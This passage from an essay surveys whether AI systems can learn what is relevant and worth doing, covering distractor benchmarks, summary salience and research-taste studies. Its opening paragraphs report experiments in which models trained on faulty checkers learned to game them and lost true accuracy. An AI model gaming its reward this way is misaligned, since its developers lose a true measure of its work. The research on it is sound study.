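In most tasks nobody can measure reward hacking exactly, because the only score available for each attempt is the faulty one. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) avoids this problem by using tasks based on policies written as computer code, where a program can determine exactly whether each attempt, and each step in it, was right. The researchers built seven faulty checkers, each with an error at a single stage, and compared training on a faulty reward with training on the exact one. Models trained with one of the faulty checkers had a lower true score than models trained on the exact reward in every repeat of the experiment, and the difference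 was statistically significant in most repeats. A second faulty checker, built differently, lowered the true score even more.

Researchers disagree about how common this is. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) cites some studies in which training worked well despite faulty checkers and any hacking came from the original model, and others in which training made hacking worse. In its own experiments, two repairs that removed the same number of checking errors led to true accuracies that differed by up to 38 percentage points. A developer therefore cannot tell how much harm a checker's errors will do just by counting them.

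All these experiments depend on someone knowing the right answer. A company that rewards an AI system for choosing good projects has no exact score to compare with the measured one, and it may take years to notice that the system has learned to choose projects that merely look good.

### Which kinds of importance a reward can supply

Reward can clearly teach relevance. The invoice program learned which file to open without being given a rule, and AlphaZero learned which features of a Go position matter. Even a model that games its checker has learned precisely which features of an answer affect its score. The doubt is whether this learning carries over to unfamiliar situations. In 2025, Sutton told Patel that researchers have no reliable automatic way to make a network generalize well, and Sutskever expressed a similar worry. Neither suggested that the problem was unsolvable.

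Reward can also teach a system to judge what is worth doing, if the larger goal is fixed and reliable results come back often enough. A system that runs thousands of short experiments could learn which ones tend to be worth running. It could not learn which ten-year research programme to begin this way, because it would never see enough of them finish. It would need to apply judgement learned from shorter tasks, or learn from people who have seen how such programmes turn out. No reward can teach a system whether the goal behind the reward is worth pursuing, although most jobs do not require anyone to settle that.

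Whether reward can produce caring depends on what caring is. Training on rewards can make a system pursue an outcome persistently, as Bostrom's paperclip maker does, but Haugeland and Smith would not call that caring. Byrnes's account of human drives suggests that the right reward function might produce something closer to what they mean by caring, but nobody knows how to write it.

The claim that current methods will not soon teach AI systems what is important is therefore too general to use in a forecast. It is weakest for work a program can check in seconds and strongest for choices that take years to prove right or wrong. A forecaster who relies on it should first estimate how much of the work that counts towards AGI consists of such choices.

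## Can a model learn what matters from human text?

Rewards alone cannot teach a system which ten-year research programme to begin, but people have written a great deal about how such programmes turned out. Large language models learn from that writing during pretraining, and some AI researchers think this gives the models a sense of what matters.

### The argument from prediction

The argument runs roughly like this:

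1. What people write depends on what they noticed and what they thought worth mentioning.
2. So a model that predicts their writing well has to capture what people treat as relevant and worthwhile.
3. Larger models predict text better, so they should capture it better.

Suppose the training text includes an email from the linen company: "The hospital's invoices were wrong because the price list was out of date." When a model reaches "because the", it gives a probability to every possible next fragment of text. The training program then penalizes it by −log₂(p), where p is the probability it gave the fragment that came next. A model that has not learned what affects an invoice might give "price" a probability of 0.05, for a penalty of 4.3, while one that has might give it 0.5, for a penalty of 1. Training therefore favours whatever in the network links invoices to prices rather than to, say,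 the colour of the delivery van.

Text also contains judgements of worth, in reviews, obituaries and the minutes of meetings where somebody cancels a project. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) argue in *OMNI* that language models have already absorbed human ideas of what is interesting, because people naturally write about what they find interesting or boring.

The second step is weaker than it looks. People write about what is surprising and leave out what everyone around them knows, so newspapers report plane crashes and not safe landings. Perhaps nobody at the linen company ever wrote down which spreadsheet to trust. Text also contains plenty of bad judgement, and a good predictor must be able to continue a foolish memo as well as a wise one. At best, then, pretraining gives a model detailed knowledge of how people judge. Researchers have to test separately whether the model applies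 good judgement when it works on a task.

### What attention weights measure

Nearly all large language models use a mechanism called attention, and the name makes it tempting to look there for a sense of importance. Attention lets the network combine information from different parts of a text. For the fragment it is processing, the network computes a list of numbers called a query, q. For each fragment i that it can draw on, it computes two more lists, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. It then combines them in three steps:

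sᵢ = (q · kᵢ) / √d

wᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …)

output = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

The score sᵢ measures how well the query matches the key, and d is the number of entries in each. The second line turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the third uses them to mix the values.

Suppose the network is processing "wet" in Haugeland's sentence about the raincoat in the bathtub, "because it was still wet", and the words "raincoat", "bathtub" and "because" get scores of 3, 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 23.8. Dividing each by the total gives weights of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so most of the information comes from "raincoat". Training shapes how the network calculates the queries and keys, and the weights differ from sentence to sentence.

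An attention weight is still not a judgement of importance. Weights are relative, so three scores of −5 give each fragment a weight of one third, just as three scores of 5 do. A fragment can therefore get a large weight only because the others matched worse. A fragment with a large weight can also contribute almost nothing, if the numbers in its value are close to zero. A model performs many of these calculations in every layer, each with its own weights, so no single calculation shows what the whole model relies on.

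Models can also give large attention weights to irrelevant material. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo et al., 2026) added distracting material to test questions and found that models attended disproportionately to it, especially when they answered wrongly. Researchers have to look at a model's answers to find out whether it can tell what is relevant.

### The frame problem as a test question

Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, turned the frame problem into a prompt. The model plays a city guide and receives ten facts, including an old café on the street, a building that could collapse at any moment, mimosa in bloom in a park and train delays. A visitor wants to go to the library, and the model has to say which facts affect the route and which it can ignore. The prompt then adds that the path near the café has closed and that the visitor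 wants to take a train to a museum afterwards, which makes the café and the train delays relevant when they hardly mattered before.

Oka gave the prompt to 13 models five times each. GPT-4o marked the answers out of 60 on criteria such as selecting relevant information and adapting to the update. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, GPT-4o itself 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. The small open models averaged between 0 and 28. Size made a large difference within the Llama 3.2 family, as the scaling argument predicts. The version with about a billion adjustable values averaged 1.8, and the version with about three billion averaged 27.8, after similar training to follow instructions.

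A second prompt addressed the *symbol grounding problem*, the question of how symbols come to mean something to the system that uses them. Models had to write a story about an imaginary object, the "kluben", described as warm, soft, elastic and light-absorbing, and give an account of its inner traits. Most models did better on this than on the route prompt, and o3 averaged 56.6. But a good story about klubens shows fluency and imagination, which Searle would not count as understanding.

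The route test bears more directly on relevance, but it is small. It has a single scenario, and the only grader was one of the models being tested, although Oka hid the models' names from it. More importantly, the prompt lists all ten facts. Dennett's robot R2D1 could have sorted ten implications, but it had thousands. The results suggest that the leading models of early 2025 could sort a short list by relevance and revise the sorting when the goal changed. They are little evidence of whether a system can find the right fact among everything it knows.

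### Adding irrelevant information

A more common test is to add irrelevant material to a problem that a model can already solve. In 2023 and 2024, researchers found that an irrelevant sentence could make models fail at school arithmetic, and some concluded that the models were matching patterns rather than reasoning.

That conclusion was too broad, and the models have since improved. GSM-Symbolic, one of the best-known studies, also reported that models did worse when only the names and numbers in a problem changed. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated that test with 20 of the original models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. They did not repeat the test with irrelevant clauses. But Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, gave Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini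 the hardest items from a 2023 set of arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences, and the models stayed highly accurate however long they reasoned.

Gema and colleagues then found distractions that did lower models' accuracy. They told models "You have an apple and an orange", inserted up to five irrelevant mathematical statements, and asked how many fruits there were. The answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% with five distractors, while o3's was much steadier. In one version, the prompt mentioned a board game, a video game and a 13% chance that they were imported. After long reasoning, Claude Opus 4 multiplied 13 by 2 and answered that there were 26 games.

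The models seem to have treated each number as a clue because somebody had included it. That is usually sensible, since people who set puzzles rarely add pointless numbers, and a model trained on human text would learn this. Irrelevant remarks about philosophy or psychology hardly affected performance on the same counting task.

In other experiments too, irrelevant text lowered scores most when it resembled the question. Lee and colleagues tested models on 11 sets of questions, with and without added text. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 77.8 on the questions alone, 70.8 with a random document, 62.5 with an unrelated chat history and 48.0 with text that a language model had written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. This last kind of text cut its score from 84 to 33 on one set that required combining several documents, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics. Some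 of these losses may reflect misplaced trust more than poor judgement of relevance, because text written to resemble the question can point towards a wrong answer.

*QMFOL* (2026) avoids that difficulty by using logic puzzles, where extra rules can be irrelevant without being false. A real rule might be that every student who has passed the exam and taken the final course can graduate. To make an irrelevant rule, a program either copies a rule and replaces one of its properties with a new one, or links a property from the puzzle to others that the solution doesn't use. The models had to decide whether a conclusion was true, false or impossible to determine.

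| Model | Correct with no distractors | Correct with 20 distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 98.1% | 96.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.9% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.7% | 50.4% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 68.1% | 54.7% |

Qwen3-32B still got 75.7% of the original puzzles right when they came with a similar amount of filler labelled as unimportant, so the added length did not cause the drop in accuracy. GPT-5.4's accuracy also fell far less with the distractors when it could reason first, so reasoning can help a model discard irrelevant rules even though it misled Claude Opus 4 on the fruit question.

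These results only partly support the scaling argument. Distractors that cut a weaker model's margin over guessing by half or more barely affect the best models of 2026. But in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), which tested open models on short chains of deduction, resistance to irrelevant rules did not rise steadily with size. A Qwen model with 9 billion parameters made no mistakes with 128 irrelevant rules, while a DeepSeek model with 14 billion fell to 65% accuracy with 64.

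If models learn to judge relevance from text, they might also be worse at it in languages with less text. Some results in Bangla fit this. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 lost about 20% of their accuracy on school mathematics when researchers added two irrelevant details. In *DAGGER* (2026), small reasoning models lost between 14 and 20 percentage points on Bangla word problems with distractors. To show that the language was responsible, researchers would need to test the same models on the same problems in English.

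Training can reduce the problem. Lee and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, and tested it on questions with misleading text. Its average score rose from 24.6 to 31.5 when they rewarded correct answers, and to 33.4 when they also rewarded reasoning that identified the helpful information. So this model had not learned all it could about relevance from pretraining, and it learned more through fairly ordinary methods.

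Sometimes the main difficulty is badly organized information rather than irrelevant material. Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, tested five small open models and confirmed that distractors hurt most when they compete with the information the model needs. But some of the largest losses came from presenting the same information badly. Mixing up the sentences of several mathematics problems cut accuracy from 89.5% to 55.1%. A model that fails such a test may identify which sentences matter but fail to connect them. Gupta and colleagues got the idea from people, who also do worse when information is irrelevant or badly organized. None of these experiments tested people on the same problems, so they cannot show that models are more distractible than people.

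### What models keep when space runs out

In the distraction tests, each question has one right answer, which determines what is relevant. Summarizing is less clear-cut, because the writer has to decide what a reader most needs to know.

*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to measure this. The researchers had 13 models summarize medical trials, meeting transcripts and sections of research papers at lengths of 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. They then checked which questions each summary still answered, such as what condition a trial treated. If a model drops the least important material first, the questions that even its shortest summaries answer show what it treats as most important.

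The models prioritized information consistently. Their summaries of medical trials included the condition and the focus of the study even when limited to 10 words, whereas statistical significance appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. How often trials reported a fact did not explain this order, because some rarely reported facts kept a steady place in the summaries.

Eighteen experts rated the importance of the same questions from 1 to 5. The summaries of the best-matching model, Llama 3.1 70B, had a rank correlation of only 0.35 with the experts' ratings, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship. When models rated the questions directly, GPT-4o matched the experts best, at 0.53.

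These figures should be judged against how little the experts agreed with each other, since a model cannot closely match a human standard that people do not share. The correlations between experts were 0.60 for meetings, 0.46 for medical trials, 0.26 for papers on language processing and 0.16 for astrophysics, an average of about 0.37.

All three physicians gave statistical results the top importance score of 5, but the models' summaries implied a score of about 2.5. For astrophysics papers, the summaries implied a score of 4.6 for a study's broader context. The experts gave it 2.4 on average, and two of them explained that a specialist would already know it. The models appear to have written for a general reader, which is a reasonable guess when nobody has specified the reader but a poor one if the reader is a physician deciding on a treatment.

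The models' direct ratings of importance were also an unreliable guide to what their summaries kept, with a correlation of 0.56 at best. All 13 models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better, but the gap is a reason to study a model's behavior as well as its ratings.

### Language models as judges of what is interesting

Some researchers already use models to pick out worthwhile tasks for training other systems. They work on *open-ended learning*, in which a system keeps acquiring new skills without a fixed final goal. It must choose what to practise next from an endless supply of tasks. Designers can limit it to tasks it is getting better at, but endlessly many of those are trivial. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that keeps learning forever to arrange silverware in slightly different ways. Rewarding curiosity does not rule this out either.

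Zhang and colleagues' system, OMNI, asks a language model instead. It works in four steps:

1. Estimate how fast the agent's success rate on each task is changing, and give faster-changing tasks more weight.
2. Tell the language model which tasks the agent already does well, and ask which of the others people would find interesting to learn next.
3. Multiply the weight of every task that the model calls boring by 0.001.
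4. Choose the next task at random, in proportion to the weights.

One test used Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, with 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones and 1,023 extremely hard ones. Suppose the agent is improving equally fast at all the interesting and boring tasks and not at all at the hard ones. An agent that chose tasks by progress alone would spend 15/105 of its time, or 14%, on interesting ones. If the language model sorts the tasks correctly, the boring ones together count as only 90 × 0.001 = 0.09 of an interesting task, and the share rises to 15/15.09, or over 99%. Zhang and colleagues report that OMNI beat both random choice and progress alone in Crafter and two other simulated worlds.

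The Crafter experiment shows that a model's judgement can be good enough to save a learner a lot of wasted practice. But the researchers decided which 15 tasks were interesting, and they made the boring ones by changing numbers, as in "collect 7 wood". GPT-3, the 2020 model that judged the tasks, could recognize that collecting seven pieces of wood is much like collecting six, but recognizing a promising line of research is much harder.

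A successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), removes the fixed list. A language model invents tasks and writes their code, then a model compares each new task with the most similar ones in an archive and decides whether it is interestingly new. The paper compares this to checking the literature before publishing an idea. The archive can keep growing, but nothing outside the model checks its judgments of what is interesting. If the model overrates some kind of task, the archive will fill with that kind.

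### Where nobody has judged yet

Critics can accept all these results and still object that the model's judgement is second-hand. *Machines of Meaning* (Nunes and Antunes, 2024) quotes the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who argued that any meaning in a system of symbols is "parasitic on the fact that the symbols have meaning for us". A model's judgements about what matters could depend on ours in the same way. It can report that a cure for malaria would matter more than a new flavour of crisps because people have said as much, in many ways. It would have nothing to repeat on a question that nobody has considered.

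One reply is that people also borrow most of their judgement, just as they borrow their categories. The analyst learned what matters to a company from teachers, managers and colleagues, and she applies it to cases that none of them saw. Models also do more than repeat judgements. Oka's city was not in any textbook, but the better models still worked out that a train delay matters once the visitor needs a train.

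The reply explains how borrowed standards can extend to new cases, but not how anyone finds out that the standards are wrong. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents drift, and most geologists dismissed the idea for decades. A model trained on everything geologists had written by 1950 would probably have rated it a poor research topic. So would most geology students of the time, who had learned from the same books. Geologists changed their minds largely because of new evidence from the sea floor, which they could not have found by rereading existing work.

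Nunes and Antunes similarly argue that understanding depends on how a system is connected to the world, and they reject the view that only biological material can support it. By their definition, a symbol becomes grounded when an agent updates its picture of the world by experiencing situations where the symbol is relevant. The agent's own goals determine what counts as relevant. Pretraining on text does not provide this grounding, but an AI system that runs experiments and learns from the results would have at least some of it.

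The objection should delay a forecast more if AGI would often have to judge what matters without useful precedents. The analyst's choice between fixing the invoices and winning back two hospitals is new in its details, but thousands of managers have faced similar choices and written about them. A scientist deciding whether to abandon a field's accepted theory has far fewer cases to learn from, and many people who wrote about those cases at the time were wrong.

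## How well do current models judge which research is worth doing?

Most tests of whether AI models can judge what is worth doing use research as the example, usually research on AI itself. But it can take decades to learn whether research was worth doing. Geologists took about fifty years to find out that Wegener's theory of continental drift had deserved their time. Nobody testing a model can wait that long, so researchers compare the model's choices with something they can measure sooner.

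### What stands in for the truth

The quickest substitute is expert opinion, but experts often disagree. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) cites an analysis of 48 studies in which agreement between peer reviewers was 0.17, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Experts can also agree and be wrong, as the geologists were. Their opinion of an idea may also prove wrong when someone carries it out. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) describes earlier work in which experts rated language models' ideas as more novel than those of human researchers, but that advantage disappeared when researchers carried out the ideas.

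Citation counts reflect what a whole field found useful, but also how well known the authors are and where the paper appeared. They take years to build up, and a paper can have a high count because many people cite it to refute it. Journal rank is available sooner and reflects which work editors thought deserved a place in a leading journal, but editors see only projects that researchers finished and submitted.

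Researchers can also look at what a field did next. This shows the directions people chose but leaves out the alternatives they didn't take, some of which may have been better. Measured results are the most solid substitute, but they show only whether an idea worked. A trivial idea can work, and a failed experiment can be very valuable if it rules out a theory that everyone believed.

### Agreeing with experts

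In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models prefer the same research proposals as experienced researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent AI systems from causing harm. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that existing tests had missed. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Each proposal had four reviewers, who discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

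At first, the researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues also analyzed the disagreements. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 23% the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work. Only 21% of the disagreements came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently, which is closest to a disagreement about worth.

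For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher's scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that other researchers would agree with that researcher's preference 77% of the time, but this estimate often combines scores from two people who each scored only one of the proposals. On the 50 pairs for which one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

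The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Nearly all the others scored close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models at other tasks. The test had only 92 pairs, so luck can easily move a score by ten points. Even Fable 5 therefore did only slightly better than someone might by guessing, and the test cannot rank the models reliably.

Some of the gap arose because the models focused on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, which the instructions told everyone not to do. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. Given its overall score, that means it was right on only about four of the 18 pairs that shared a question, where guessing would have given nine. It seems to have consistently applied the wrong standard to those pairs. When Baig and colleagues hid the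 question, models' accuracy on the 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, relied instead on each project's own authors, who know it best. The study described the goals and results of 19 machine-learning papers to models and offered them two directions for the next stage of each project, one from the paper itself and one from a similar paper. For example, one project had trained AI systems to search biomedical papers. Its authors suggested letting the systems follow citations, and the alternative was to let human experts approve or redirect the systems' decisions.

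Eight models were given 80 such pairs in both orders. They chose the authors' direction both times for 45% to 67.5% of the pairs, while guessing would give 25%. In a small trial with ten people, who saw each pair in only one order, 61% of the choices matched the authors'.

Trehan and Chopra stress that the direction the authors chose may not be the better one. A program could also score well on their measure without judging the research. In 64 of the 80 pairs, the text of the authors' direction was more similar to the project description than the alternative was. A program that always chose the more similar text would therefore have matched the authors 80% of the time, more often than any of the models did.

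### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tested a smaller kind of decision, which is what step to take next in an investigation. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes 129 moments from real sessions in which its researchers used Claude to investigate an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. At each moment, the researcher took a detour that sent the work off course. Several Claude models saw only what happened before the detour and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the researcher's step or the model's was better.

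The judge preferred the model's step 51% of the time for Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview, its best in April 2026. But Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher's choice left room for improvement, and says the test is not a like-for-like comparison. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' steps only about 20% of the time.

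If Mythos Preview wins 64% of comparisons after a poor human choice and 20% after a good one, it would win half of all comparisons only if about 68% of the researchers' choices were poor (0.68 × 0.64 + 0.32 × 0.20 ≈ 0.5). That seems unlikely at a leading AI company, so the researchers were probably still better overall. This calculation is rough because many decisions are neither clearly good nor clearly poor, and Anthropic gives no result for those.

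The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, because both models were tested on the same 129 moments. It suggests that models improved quickly over five months. The result is open to doubt, though, because the judge had information about where the researcher's step had led but had to estimate where the model's would have led. The judge was also a Claude model comparing Claude's suggestions with a person's, although the 20% result shows that it didn't always prefer Claude's.

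Much of this test measures whether the model can spot what is relevant, rather than whether it can judge what is worth doing. The researcher had already decided that the crashing training run deserved attention, and the model had to work out which clue to follow. Anthropic itself says people still have an advantage in choosing which problems matter.

### Predicting what will work

A researcher who can predict the results of experiments will waste less time on the ones that fail. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, measured how well models make such predictions. They had models propose 288 changes to programs for eight machine-learning tasks, such as identifying dog breeds in photographs, then make each change and record the new score. Five models predicted each new score in advance from the code and a description of the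 change.

Claude Opus 5.5 predicted best. It correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the ideas, and its predictions shared about half their variation with the actual changes (R² = 0.49). Under a simple statistical model used by Bansal and colleagues, someone who always ran the idea with the best prediction would gain √0.49, or 70%, as much over an average idea as someone who always ran the best idea available. With predictions from Kimi K3, the weakest of the five models, they would gain 36% as much.

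Predictions this good would already save a research group a lot of computing time. However, half the ideas in the test were meant to make the score worse, so the direction of each change was probably easier to guess than if all the ideas had been meant to help. All five models also underestimated the largest changes, which are the ones a researcher most wants to find.

Experience with similar experiments seems to help a great deal. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) used more than 2,600 records of past experiments and found that giving a model knowledge from earlier experiments could improve its ranking of new ones more than switching models or letting it reason for longer. Researchers can also train models on published results, which often show which of two ideas did better. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026)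 assembled 11,488 pairs of ideas for this purpose.

In all these tests, somebody had already chosen the score to improve, but Kanke gave models more freedom. Six models, working either alone or as a team of copies, each read seven new papers on language processing. For each paper, the model proposed five small experiments that might show whether a new direction deserved a larger study. It estimated each experiment's chance of reaching a threshold it had set, and ranked the five. Fresh copies of two of the six models then tried to run every experiment, and three models judged the results.

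The judges rated 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new. About three in five experiments from the four larger models met this standard, compared with about one in five from the two smaller ones. But 44% of all 415 experiments were predictable enough to appear on lists of obvious follow-ups that models had written after reading only the original paper. The judging models rated only 73 of the 194 as going beyond the paper in a way few researchers would have thought of.

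The models were better at coming up with experiments than at choosing between them. A model's favourite matched the judges' top choice more often than a random pick would have, but Kanke found no evidence that it was a better choice than the first experiment the model had written down.

No people rated these experiments, and two of the three judges were models that had also proposed experiments. The ratings of "valuable" therefore reflect the opinions of models much like the ones tested. AI companies also seem to be cautious. Kanke cites a risk assessment in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found no evidence that any of four leading companies relied on AI agents to set research agendas.

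### Proposing what a field goes on to do

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared models' ideas with what human researchers did next. They gave six models a library of papers from four areas of computing, none later than 2025, and collected more than 90,000 research proposals. They then compared these with papers published in the same areas between January and August 2026. Another language model checked whether two documents matched on each of five points, including the problem, the approach and the research plan.

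Rarer kinds of match count for more. Each point of comparison has a weight of −log₂(p), where p is the share of human papers that match another human paper on that point. In machine-learning systems research, 28% of human papers matched another on the problem and 4% on the approach, so the weights are 1.8 and 4.6. A match on the approach counts about two and a half times as much as a match on the problem.

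On average, the models' proposals matched human papers only 18% as well as human papers matched one another. For the literature they cited, the figure was 26%. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is turning a direction into a concrete approach. In one example, a paper and a proposal both dealt with AI models that run slowly because they keep fetching parts of themselves from storage. The human researchers retrained the model to reuse recently fetched parts. The AI proposal was to predict which parts the model would need and fetch them early.

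That proposal may be good, so failing to match does not always show poor taste. The detailed results also only partly support the conclusion. Zhong and colleagues break down the matches for two models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash generally fell further behind on approaches and plans than on problems, as the conclusion suggests, but Llama 4 Scout reached about a third of the human level on all three. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was also far behind on problems. It matched the problems of 1% to 3.5% of human papers, depending on the area and the instructions, while human papers matched one another's problems 19% to 28% of the time.

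Expert ratings are a more basic reason to doubt that matches measure taste. Eleven reviewers assessed 192 proposals and papers without knowing which were which. Llama 4 Scout, which had matched the most human ideas, got by far the worst overall rating, 22.5 out of 100, while the human papers averaged 49.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched few human ideas but averaged 46.9, and reviewers rated its proposals higher than the human papers for soundness and contribution.

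The reviewers' ratings suggest that when a model's proposals matched few human papers, it was not usually because the model had found good ideas that people overlooked. The reviewers gave the models' proposals 50 out of 100 for their chance of success and the human papers 71, and the proposals that resembled no human paper did worst. But the human papers had an advantage because they came from completed projects. The reviewers also guessed correctly that a proposal was AI-generated 86% of the time, so prejudice against AI writing could have lowered the models' scores. And most of the six models were small or cheap, so the results may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

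### Learning from citations and journals

If what researchers cite and publish reflects their judgement of which research is worth doing, models might learn that judgement from citation and publication records. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on about 720,000 pairs of papers. The papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had many more citations. A model read both titles and abstracts and earned a reward of 1 for choosing the more cited paper.

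Training on citations raised the accuracy of a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters from 69.7% to 82.7% on 1,000 test pairs of papers. The trained model did equally well on papers from 2025, after the training data ended. It also chose the conference submission with the better review scores 88.5% of the time, although it had not trained on review scores. Training still helped when both papers in a pair had links to the same senior researcher, so the model had learned more than which research groups are famous.

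GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% with no special training, which suggests it had already learned a good deal from human text about what attracts citations. But both models had an easier task than a researcher choosing a project. The test left out pairs with similar numbers of citations, which would be the hardest to judge. Abstracts also usually give the result, whereas a researcher has to choose a project before knowing it.

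Tong and colleagues then used a trained judge to reward a second model for the ideas it proposed. Three other language models preferred its ideas to those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time. Most of that improvement did not depend on training the judge on citations, because the preference rate was already 73% with rewards from an untrained judge. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, so we don't know whether they were better or only more appealing to language models.

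Gong and colleagues trained models in eight social sciences to predict which of four ranks of journal had published an article. The models saw only the article's research question and theory, not its methods or results, so they had to judge the idea. Accuracy for the best trained model in each field ranged from 55% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology, compared with 25% for guessing.

In management, they also tested 48 journal editors and editorial board members. The editors' majority vote was right 41.6% of the time, while a small trained model reached 59.2%. Eleven leading models without this training averaged 31.1%.

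That last figure seems mainly to reflect that the untrained models don't know where journals set their standards, rather than that they have almost no taste. Six of the eleven never put an article in the lowest level. Although the untrained models could not grade ideas, they could compare them fairly well. When asked which of two articles had appeared in the better journal, GPT-5.2 was right 78.7% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 77.3%. A GPT-4.1 model reached 84.3% with training and 76% without it.

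Gong and colleagues call journal rank a proxy for how a field evaluates work, and don't claim that it measures true quality. They found that a model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 rated about 50% too many recent articles as exceptional, which they attribute to rising competition for space in the top journals. More submissions don't make a research question less valuable, so these models must have learned how selective journals were as well as which ideas were good.

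*The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores 300 papers in six fields by combining several proxies for taste. Citations make up 29.5% of the score, journal rank 15.3%, and the size and international spread of the team 10.1%. More than half of the score therefore depends on who wrote the paper and how people received it. A mathematics paper with one author would score lower than an otherwise equal paper with twenty co-authors in six countries.

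Ten models estimated these scores, and several did much better once they could look up citations and journals in a database, which is a useful ability but not judgement. For the three parts of the score that measure novelty and disruption of earlier work, the models' estimates were almost uncorrelated with the official values, even with database access. Those values also came from formulas, and the benchmark has no expert ratings of the papers to check them against, so it is hard to say whether the models or the formulas were at fault.

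### Why the results seem to conflict

Much of the conflict between these numbers comes from how the cases were selected. Anthropic's figures of 64% and about 20% come from the same kind of test, and differ mainly because the researchers had chosen badly in one set of moments and well in the other. Selection affects the human scores too. In TASTE, people agreed with each other 77% of the time on pairs where one of them was confident and saw a large difference. They agreed only 53% of the time before Baig and colleagues selected such pairs, so the 77% figure does not measure how well researchers judge proposals in general.

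The pairs also differ in difficulty. The proposals in TASTE all came from one model and one small field, whereas the papers in the citation study had different authors and very different citation counts, so it is not surprising that models do better on the citation task.

Expert time is expensive, so human baselines are too rare to tell us much about how models compare with people. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) had 1,585 test pairs but collected human predictions for only 45. Five experts judged each of those pairs, together spending more than 45 minutes on it. Kanke's study has no human baseline, so we don't know whether a person who wrote five experiments would have picked the best one more reliably than the models did.

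Longer reasoning helped in some studies but not in others. With more reasoning, Fable 5's agreement with safety researchers rose from 48% to 60%, and Opus 5.5 predicted the results of experiments better, but GPT-5.5 did no better at guessing journal levels. A likely explanation is that a model can work out some of an experiment's consequences by thinking, but can learn a journal's standards only from examples.

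Once we allow for these differences, the studies are reasonably consistent. Models are good at recognizing the kind of work a field rewards and at predicting results where similar experiments are common, but they are less good at choosing between several plausible ideas of their own. Training can easily improve their ability to recognize what a field rewards, because there is a large record of how past work was judged. There is no comparable record of the projects people decided against.

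### Predicting approval and knowing what is valuable

A model that predicts a field's opinions perfectly might still misjudge what is valuable. Tong and colleagues defend their approach with David Hume's argument that a standard of taste can come from the combined verdict of qualified judges. This defence is reasonable for ordinary cases. Scientists cite work partly because it helps them, so citations carry information about value.

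The difference matters when the judges are wrong. Suppose a field judges 1,000 ideas and gets 950 of them right. On a test based on those verdicts, a model that copies every verdict, including the 50 wrong ones, will score 100%, while a model that judges all 1,000 ideas correctly will score 95%. The test therefore ranks the better model lower, and training on the same verdicts would teach that model to misjudge the 50 ideas the field got wrong.

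Hume's defence also assumes that the judges form their opinions independently of the model. If AI systems trained on citations begin to choose many of a field's projects, they will influence which papers exist to be cited. A topic could then stay popular because models predicted it would, and citations would gradually become worse evidence of what is useful.

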